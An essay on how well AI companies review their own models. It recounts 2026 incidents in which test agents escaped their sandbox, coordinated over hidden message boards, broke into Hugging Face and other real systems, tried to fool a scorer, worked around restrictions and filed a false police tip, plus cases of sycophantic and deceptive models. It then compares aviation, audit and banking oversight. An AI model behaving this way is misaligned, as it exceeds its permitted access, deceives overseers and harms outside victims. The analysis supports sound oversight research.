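In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sealed computing environment and switched off the safeguards that protect its public products, in order to measure the models' full ability. The models found a way onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no reason to start the checks that precede a public release.

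Two employees had warned top executives about this kind of testing months earlier, according to a New York Times report based partly on their emails and excerpted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). They worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed.

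*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarises more of the same report in Chinese. OpenAI employees said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the everyday security decisions. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

According to this account, the warning reached people who could have acted on it, but they put the schedule first. Emails are better evidence than later recollections. But executives at a large company receive many warnings, and outsiders don't know how many other warnings OpenAI's leaders heeded or how many proved groundless.

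Later signs were much more specific. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not yet understand these signs on 5 July |
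| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to a cyber test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service that hosted the board | They took the service offline, repaired it and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | Staff resumed the cyber tests |
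| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a security incident the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

The team in May and the responders on 27 June had both seen agents using a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the 5 July response were unaware of the board and its significance. They treated the problem as a software flaw, fixed it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

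The most revealing decision came on 27 June, when the on-call staff could recommend a stop and had good evidence that agents were communicating in a way nobody had approved. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were vague on these points.

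Under one particularly good new rule, responders must pause an activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This shifts the burden of proof, because in June somebody would have had to justify stopping an important test.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident. An alert also helps only if the recipient acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead to a stop.

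### What outsiders added to OpenAI's account

Hugging Face affected the outcome less than readers might infer from the dates, because OpenAI would probably have stopped the tests at about the same time without outside help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity on the company's own systems, where they had gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

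Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI understand what its agents had done. Two of the credentials in the agents' files matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced while responding to the intrusion. The Decoder reported that by then Hugging Face had been dealing with an unknown attacker for days and had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI also invited METR and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the test's answers, which many people had assumed they were looking for.

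METR's report improves the public's understanding of the models but adds little about how OpenAI's staff acted. METR's scope excluded the company's investigation process, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training, so the report can't explain why the sightings in May weren't escalated or why on-call staff let the test continue in June. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but it was working for the company's lawyers.

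OpenAI's report also leaves out the instructions its researchers gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those instructions would help readers judge whether the researchers who set up the test had told the agents what was off limits.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done something similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reading transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. They told the evaluation partner and contacted the victims on 27 July, and published the findings on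 30 July.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic had the transcripts all along but looked for incidents only when a rival's bad news prompted it to. Its staff then found them in a day. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing.

The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside firm that designs cyber evaluations. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection. Whenever an integrated company hands part of its testing to a contractor, it reintroduces the sort of gap between builder and user that integration is supposed to prevent.

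In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Samples are bad at finding rare events. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. If a company checks each run with probability s, the chance that it checks at least one of six bad runs is

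1 − (1 − s)⁶

If a problem appears in six transcripts, a random 10% sample has a 47% chance of including at least one of them, and a 1% sample has only a 6% chance. The reviewer must then recognise the problem in the transcript. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why a company can monitor its model honestly for months and still miss a serious incident.

The full scan also missed a case. It surfaced while staff were assembling files for METR, which had agreed to review the incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first scan. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that all four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same partner.

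Anthropic's staff found the extra case, which the search had missed, when they went through the files to prepare for METR's review. An outside review can therefore be useful before the outsider reads anything. The wider search is reassuring about evaluations from other sources, although the first scan must also have seemed thorough when Anthropic published its results.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

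On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

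In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police had the tip from the start but could not know that a model had written it during a test, because only Anthropic had records that could show this. A hacked company may find traces of an intruder, but someone who receives a false message from a model depends almost entirely on the company running the model to discover and disclose the mistake.

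Anthropic could have found the incident sooner with better monitoring, and could then have telephoned the police. The harm was slight only because the tip was easy to dismiss. A more convincing tip might have led detectives to investigate an innocent person for two months. The American reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days probably wouldn't have applied, since they cover only critical safety incidents.

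After the July breach, OpenAI learned of further intrusions by its agents. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, says that OpenAI kept at least one of them quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch, Turner and Scorah support AI whistleblowers and argue strongly against self-policing. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded part of their point, saying of the disclosures, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

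### Two OpenAI releases

Testers raised a concern about OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, but the company released the update anyway. In the incidents above, by contrast, staff missed a problem or failed to pass it on.

An update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made its model sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated test results had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have measured this. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, after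 many users had complained.

OpenAI's account does not indicate that anyone silenced the testers. The company set their concern aside because it was an impression and the evidence against it was numerical. Those numbers were also a poor guide to sycophancy, because people often enjoy flattery. A trial that measures whether users like a model may score a more sycophantic one higher.

OpenAI responded by changing its release process. It said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly and the other results looked good.

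In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

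The reviewers of GPT-6.1 had a great advantage over the testers of GPT-4o because they could compare test results with a standard. The rules that OpenAI adopted in 2025 may not fully explain the decision to hold back GPT-6.1, because the Hugging Face breach had also made another failure much more damaging. The decision may also have been easier than it looks, because customers had received GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and OpenAI was able to release GPT-6.2 in November. Holding back the first model of a new generation while a competitor was ahead would be a much harder test for the reviewers.

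Users forced OpenAI to reverse the GPT-4o update within days of its public release. Press accounts attribute the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 to internal tests. That makes it the clearest public example of self-review stopping a finished model, though outsiders have not seen the tests, the standard applied or any arguments for releasing it.

### Three dismissals and two accounts

On 1 October 2026, days after the news about GPT-6.1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

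In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said of the three fired researchers that a thorough investigation "found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

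The researchers dispute this in a letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not believe they ever dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking information for a September article about monitoring problems in OpenAI's Astra models.

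Their accounts of the company's reasons differ. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, says the company objected to how much he talked to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work, and the IT department had not removed it despite her request. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

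The main dispute is whether there were clear rules to break. OpenAI says its policies were clear, but the letter says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as the work went on. Dated copies of the policies, and of any messages that breached them, would probably settle much of this, but neither side has published them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, a broader charge that is harder to prove.

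OpenAI may well be right. A company must be able to dismiss employees who mishandle secrets, including safety staff, and it will share less with outside assessors if it can't trust its staff to follow the rules. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company under investigation decided whether its employee had been too open with the investigators. This is a serious conflict of interest even if the decision was correct. A body outside management could have examined the evidence and told staff whether it supported the dismissals.

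The dismissals could affect other reviewers whichever account is true. Employees who help an assessor decide every day which questions to answer and which files to share. If the limits are unclear and the penalty is losing their job, sharing less is safer for them. Whistleblower laws may not help, since they mainly protect reports of danger or wrongdoing to managers or authorities, not routine conversations with an assessor.

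Those who wrote the letter feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. It did not do so, at least in the following weeks, and on 16 November it named METR as one of four organisations in its pilot of embedded assessments. The more lasting question is whether the employees who now work with those assessors have written rules about what they may say.

### Boeing's reviewers

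In the United States, aircraft manufacturers' employees have long done part of the government's certification work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of every design. In 2019, its acting head told Congress that ending this delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing ran a unit of about 1,500 people, some of whom could approve work on the FAA's behalf while remaining on Boeing's payroll. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit.

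Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program called MCAS received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Later inquiries examined how a design with this weakness had passed certification.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's automated flight-control system, MCAS, activated without reason, and he called the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House transportation committee's 2020 final report, found that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA. Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf also knew of it and did not report it. The report describes other cases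 in which such employees raised a concern inside Boeing but not with the FAA.

The reporting lines help explain this. The FAA used to appoint individual representatives at Boeing and deal with them directly. Under the newer programme, Boeing chose them and they worked through Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation authorities also heard of such pressure, and found in its *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019) that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

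As the programme went on, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing, including work on MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need. That group did not learn that Boeing had extended MCAS to operate at much lower speeds, and references to the system were removed from pilots' manuals.

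The FAA's own conduct complicates the lesson. The House committee reported cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a software fix. Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, China the day after the second crash and Europe a day later.

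Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system of delegation was effective and worth keeping, and that certifying the aircraft as an entirely new design would not necessarily have made it safer. These conclusions are a good reason not to assume that a government engineer would have caught every error. They do not rebut the finding that employees with delegated authority knew relevant facts and kept them inside the company.

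### What Congress changed and what the FAA gave back

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the reviewers less dependent on their managers. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA must approve the employees a large manufacturer selects for delegated work and assign its own safety advisers to them. The manufacturer's employees may contact the FAA directly, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. The FAA also may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

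The law also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024, nearly five years after the second crash. It found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with reviewers or retaliate against them. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through reviewers' salaries and the ranking that determines who loses work first in a downturn.

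The FAA had also taken back the narrower task of certifying that each aircraft is fit to fly, which is required before Boeing can deliver it. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and the FAA capped production. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority for three years. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks.

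The 2020 limits on approving designs still apply, so Boeing has not regained the authority it had when it designed MCAS. The alternating weeks could also help the FAA compare Boeing's reviewers with its own. If both find about as many defects on aircraft from the same production line, they are probably applying a similar standard. If Boeing's reviewers consistently find fewer, the FAA will know before it returns more authority to the company.

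The comparison with AI is limited because Boeing's reviewers worked to detailed public standards and the aircraft couldn't carry passengers without the FAA's approval. Reviewers at American AI companies mostly apply standards their employer wrote, and no federal agency has to approve a model before release. Aviation shows that self-review can fail even under a regulator's oversight, although the regulator also gives honest reviewers somewhere to take a concern when their managers won't listen.

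### The successes nobody hears about

Almost all these cases became public because something went wrong. When internal review works, there is usually no victim or inquiry, and the company may not want to explain why a product is late. Known cases therefore tend to make in-house review look worse than it is.

Suppose review fails in a share f of dangerous situations, that a failure becomes public with probability p, and that a successful block becomes public with probability q. The share of failures among the cases the public knows about is

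f × p / (f × p + (1 − f) × q)

Suppose review blocks 90 of 100 dangerous situations and misses 10. If half of the misses and one in 30 of the blocks become public, the public will know of five misses and three blocks. Misses will make up 63% of the known cases, although review blocked 90% of the dangerous situations.

A much worse review process could produce the same eight public cases, so counting news stories can't show which process a company has. If review missed 50 of the 100 situations and blocked the other 50, and 10% of the failures and 6% of the blocks became public, there would again be five known failures and three known blocks.

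Some cases of in-house review blocking work have become public. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, and the company discarded three days of work and resumed from an earlier version. In April, it stopped changes to its training environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has testified that there were two formal requests for delay.

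Companies choose when to publish these accounts, however. Anthropic described its February and April decisions in a post responding to the summer's incidents, when it had a strong reason to show that it could put safety first. It also admitted in the post that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

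Many failures also stay hidden. Police in Philadelphia would probably never have learned the source of their tip if Anthropic had not told them, and a search for intrusions like Anthropic's four missed one of them. A failure is most likely to become public when it harms somebody who can identify the cause, so the record could greatly undercount quieter failures, though it can also be biased in the other direction.

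The cases are still good evidence of how review fails, because one well-documented failure can show a weakness, but they are poor evidence of how often it fails. To measure how often, a company would have to record every time a reviewer asked for a delay, a restriction or a stop, along with the decision and what happened afterwards. An outside assessor could check this record against internal messages. Managers might discourage formal objections to keep the count low, so the assessor would also need to ask reviewers about objections they decided not to make.

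## Studies of internal audit and in-house model validation

Public incidents can't show how often in-house review fails, but accounting researchers have compared hundreds of companies with stronger and weaker internal audit. Their studies cover fraud and misleading accounts rather than dangerous AI models, but they address the same question of whether a company's employees can be independent enough of its managers to restrain them. The studies suggest that good internal auditors make a modest difference, and that a formal reporting line to the board achieves little by itself.

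### What the profession's standards protect

Internal auditing standards give the board, not management, control over the chief auditor's job and resources. The board usually acts through its audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's accounts and auditors. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors' access to internal information is meant to let them investigate more deeply than most outsiders can.

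The standards also require individual auditors to be competent and objective. Competence is the knowledge and skill the work needs, and objectivity is an unbiased attitude that lets auditors believe in their own findings and refuse to compromise on quality. Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, organised a large study around these two qualities.

American securities law has done less to protect internal auditors' jobs and pay. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, made audit committees responsible for hiring and firing the external auditor. It also asked whether the committees should control the internal auditor's appointment and pay, but dropped the idea. Ege recounts that most commenters on the proposed rules ignored this question. Opponents usually argued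 that audit committees already had too much to do, or that managers would feel less responsible for the company's controls.

A company can therefore follow the standards on paper while its managers keep most of the influence. One audit committee member told researchers that the head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair but that "in reality, he reports to the CEO".

### Better auditors and less misconduct

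Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, scored companies' internal audit on six components and compared the scores with two signs of earnings management, the practice of shaping reported profits to give a better impression. One sign was abnormal accruals, which are unusually large accounting entries that move income or costs between periods. The other was a tendency to meet or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with better internal audit showed less earnings management on both measures.

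Ege describes the same results more cautiously. Internal audit quality was related to abnormal accruals that lowered profits, which managers may use to take many losses at once and make later years look better, but not to those that raised profits, which usually worry investors more. More encouragingly, companies that just missed their forecast had better internal audit than those that just met it, as one would expect if good auditors sometimes stop managers from adjusting results slightly to meet a forecast.

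Ege's own study, a dissertation that became a journal article in 2015, looked at more serious behaviour. It covered 617 companies between 2000 and 2009, with 1,398 yearly observations. A company could score from 0 to 6, with a point each for:

- auditors with more experience than the median company's
- a higher share of auditors with professional certificates
- more hours of training
- not using internal audit as a training post for future managers
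- having internal audit report to the audit committee
- spending more on internal audit, relative to sales, than its industry's average

Ege then counted credible allegations of intentional misconduct by executives, such as fraud and bribery, from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits. For a company that was average in other respects, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.5 percentage point lower chance of misconduct in a year, about 30% below the base rate of 1.6%. Averaging the effect over all the companies in the sample instead gives a drop of 2.3 points, or about 24% of the overall rate.

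Reducing misconduct by a quarter would be very valuable, but most of it would remain. The result was also weaker for misconduct outside accounting, such as bribery. A higher overall score still predicted less of it, but none of the separate measures of audit quality did. This matters for AI companies because their auditors would work almost entirely outside accounting.

The data are further limited because Ege could count only misconduct that came to light. The study understates the value of good auditors if poor internal audit helps executives hide fraud, and overstates it if honest executives tend to hire good auditors.

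### Skill, independence and fear of reprisals

When Ege separated internal auditors' competence from their objectivity, competence predicted less misconduct but objectivity did not. Companies where misconduct occurred had less competent auditors at the time than similar companies did. Afterwards, the companies with misconduct appeared to hire more experienced and better-certified auditors, but their objectivity scores did not improve relative to the other companies'.

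Independence may still matter. The share of companies in the sample whose auditors reported to the audit committee rose from 51% in 2000 to more than 90% from 2004 onward, so the companies soon differed little in this respect. Ege's objectivity score also depended heavily on the size of the audit budget, which is a questionable sign of an unbiased attitude. Ege acknowledges that all the companies may already have been objective enough for extra competence to help.

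Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, used a better measure of independence, comparing the audit committee's influence over internal audit with management's. They surveyed 189 chief internal auditors at large American companies about fiscal year 2009 and measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit staff. Independence and competence improved financial reporting only when both were present. Because 96% of chief internal auditors in an earlier survey said they reported to the audit committee, Abbott and colleagues warn that this formal reporting line may be ceremonial.

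Their theory treats audit quality as a product of ability and willingness:

P(board learns of a fault) = P(auditor finds it) × P(auditor reports it, having found it)

Suppose auditors report only 10% of the faults they find. Training that raises the share they find from 50% to 90% would then raise the share the board learns about from 5% to 9%. If they reported 90% of what they find, the same training would raise the board's figure from 45% to 81%. These numbers are illustrative, but a company could waste its money in this way by hiring highly skilled reviewers and leaving them afraid to speak. Boeing's in-house certifiers knew about the slow response in the simulator, but the regulator didn't hear of it.

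Other evidence is less clear. Ege tested whether competence and objectivity reinforced each other and found no such effect, though with the weaker measure of objectivity. In Malaysia, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially found that companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, contrary to expectation. Companies with troubled accounts may invest more in auditors, which would produce this pattern even if the auditors helped.

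An experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) suggests that having internal auditors report to the board can backfire. They asked internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud by management and varied whether the auditors reported to the audit committee or to management. Ege recounts that auditors lowered their risk ratings more when they reported to the committee, because they feared that the committee would overreact and that managers would retaliate.

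This makes sense if managers still control the auditor's career. A manager who hears about a problem from the auditor can fix it quietly, but a report to the board exposes the manager to criticism. Reporting directly to the board therefore gives managers more reason to punish the auditor, and they still have the power to do it. An AI company could create the same problem by having safety reviewers report to a board committee while the head of research still decides their bonuses. To prevent this, the committee would also need to control the reviewers' appointment and pay.

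### Auditors who hope to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers, and about a third of the yearly observations in Ege's sample came from such companies. Abbott and colleagues warn that auditors who want a management job may avoid reporting problems that would annoy the people who could give them one. Christ and colleagues found higher accounting risk at companies that used internal audit as a training post, according to Ege, who used an earlier version of their 2015 study.

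The practice may also have a later benefit. In *The Influence of Management's Internal Audit Experience on Earnings Management*, Ege, Seidel and colleagues (2022) found that companies whose managers had once worked in internal audit did less "real" earnings management, which means changing actual business decisions to reach a profit target, for example by postponing useful research. The effects were strongest where the former auditors had more power or held financial jobs.

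The same rotation could therefore weaken current audits while producing better managers later. An AI company reviewing a dangerous model should give more weight to the quality of the audit, because better management in the future can't undo a bad release.

### Which studies can show cause

Experiments give the best evidence of cause because researchers can change one condition and hold the others fixed, but participants judge invented cases and don't risk their jobs. The experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose can therefore support a claim that the reporting line changed the auditors' ratings, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a real company.

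In a 1990 experiment that Ege also describes, Schneider and Wilner gave 264 participants cases with no auditor, an internal auditor or an external auditor. Internal audit discouraged misreporting only when the sums were large, the false entry overstated assets and clearly broke the accounting rules, and the manager had little to gain. By contrast, an AI company close to a launch often faces vague rules and has a great deal to gain.

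The archival studies mostly compare different companies, so they are stronger evidence of association than of causation. Ege controlled for differences in boards, audit committees, external auditors, company size and several other factors, but no one can measure everything that makes a company honest. The before-and-after comparison shows that companies tend to improve internal audit after their misconduct becomes known. This suggests that their boards think skilled auditors help, but the boards may be wrong or may just want to reassure regulators.

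The 2022 study has a stronger design in one respect because it also compares each company with itself over time. This removes the influence of lasting traits, such as a cautious culture, but not of other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a new chief executive might hire former auditors and clean up the accounts for the same reason.

Researchers could run a much better test if a rule forced some companies to create an internal audit function on a fixed date, because they could compare those companies with similar ones that already had one. In 2013, the Nasdaq stock exchange proposed such a rule for all its listed companies, but it shelved the plan after companies questioned whether the benefits justified the costs. Until someone runs such a test, Ege's reduction of 24% to 30% is best read as a plausible size for the effect, not a measurement of it.

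### How banks challenge their own models

Banks offer a closer parallel to AI companies because they build mathematical models, use them and check them in-house. A bank might use one model to decide who gets a loan and another to estimate how much it could lose in a crisis. From 2011 to 2026, the main American guidance on these practices was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

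The central idea of the guidance is "effective challenge", which it defines as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. This depends on three conditions:

- **Incentives.** Reviewers should be separate enough from the model's developers, and the bank should reward them for the quality of their criticism.
- **Competence.** They need the technical skill to analyse the model and a good knowledge of the business that uses it.
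- **Influence.** They need formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, so that somebody acts on their findings.

Abbott and colleagues' formula has no term for influence, although a reviewer can find and report a fault without getting anything changed. This seems to have happened to the OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach.

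Under the guidance, the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for building or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. Developers may do some of the testing, but an independent person must then review that work critically and carry out further checks. Separate reporting lines can help, but according to the guidance, independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". For example, a bank can demonstrate its reviewers' influence by pointing to models it changed because of their findings. This is a sensible test for AI companies too, since an organisation chart doesn't show whether a company acts on what its reviewers find.

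The guidance also warns against relying on criticism from the business units that use a model, because they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The same problem could arise at an AI company if a product team helped judge a safety test that its own next release had passed.

Staff who control model risk at a bank should have the power to restrict a model's use. If validation finds significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it has resolved them. Staff may allow temporary use before validation is complete, but with limits and a timetable for finishing the validation. An AI company could apply the same rule to internal deployment, where staff may otherwise use a new model for weeks before a full assessment.

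Internal audit then examines whether validators have the right incentives, skills and standing, and whether the bank's list of models is complete. A variation of a model should be listed separately if it needs its own validation. At an AI company, that would probably include a "helpful-only" version. Auditors who have validated models themselves are not allowed to help assess the overall system.

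### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) keeps the idea of effective challenge but makes fewer specific demands.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge needs | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and standing and influence |
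| How to judge a review | By actions and outcomes; separate reporting lines may help | By its rigour and effectiveness, not by organisational structure |
| If a review finds serious faults | Stop using the model or constrain it tightly | Consider whether to adjust or rebuild it |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
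| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed | Excluded |

The new version also says that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. The regulators have therefore given up a simple way to object to weak review before it causes harm.

There is a good argument for the change, because a fixed yearly review of a minor model can waste the time of people who should be examining an important one. But without the expectation in the guidance that a bank will suspend a seriously deficient model, a reviewer has less support when facing an impatient executive.

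The bank regulators' guidance excludes generative AI, including chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which limits banking's value as a precedent. The regulators consider these models too novel and fast-changing for the guidance and leave each bank to decide on suitable controls. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they planned to ask for information about how banks use such models.

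Banks can also compare many of their models' predictions with what happened, which AI reviewers often cannot do. Suppose a model predicts that a bank will lose more than $10 million on 1% of trading days. In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should see two or three such losses. If it sees ten, the model is almost certainly wrong. A correct model would produce ten or more in fewer than one year in a thousand, assuming that losses on different days are independent.

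AI companies could predict how often minor misbehaviour will occur in use and compare the prediction with what their monitors find. They can't test predictions about catastrophes this way, because even one would be too many and years without one prove little. In-house validation therefore has to depend much more on reviewers' judgement at an AI company than at a bank, which strengthens the case for protecting that judgement.

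### Bringing internal audit to AI companies

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) argues that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should set up an internal audit function, which is an established practice, before they invent new practices. Schuett found no sign in public information at the time that any of the leading developers had one.

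Schuett proposes that internal auditors examine how a company decides which dangerous abilities to test for and whether the results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The auditors would also challenge biased readings of ambiguous scores, since the people who build a model often evaluate it too. They could commission outside experts to try to breach the company's security, and could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only as a formality.

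The auditor would also give the board a second source of information. If a chief risk officer told directors that a model's risk was low, the chief auditor would tell them how far to trust that statement, and might warn them that the method behind it was flawed. Staff could also take concerns to the auditor, although Schuett accepts that this is not a typical part of the job. An engineer with secret information may find this easier than going to an outsider, but would need to believe that the auditor was independent of management.

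Gomez and colleagues turn the idea into a practical design by dividing the work into three levels.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Cost and need for AI specialists | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, the validity of tests, the reliability of filters | High | Quickly, as models and attacks change |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, response to incidents | Medium | More slowly |
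| Governance | Who decides, who can object, how warnings reach the board | Low | Slowest |

Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they are the most likely to delay a release and do not prevent theft of the model. Gomez and colleagues therefore favour wider coverage, with some audits at fixed intervals and others whenever circumstances change. They would combine an in-house chief auditor with outside specialists and give people different levels of access to sensitive material. Especially secret files could stay in a "clean room", a controlled environment for examining them.

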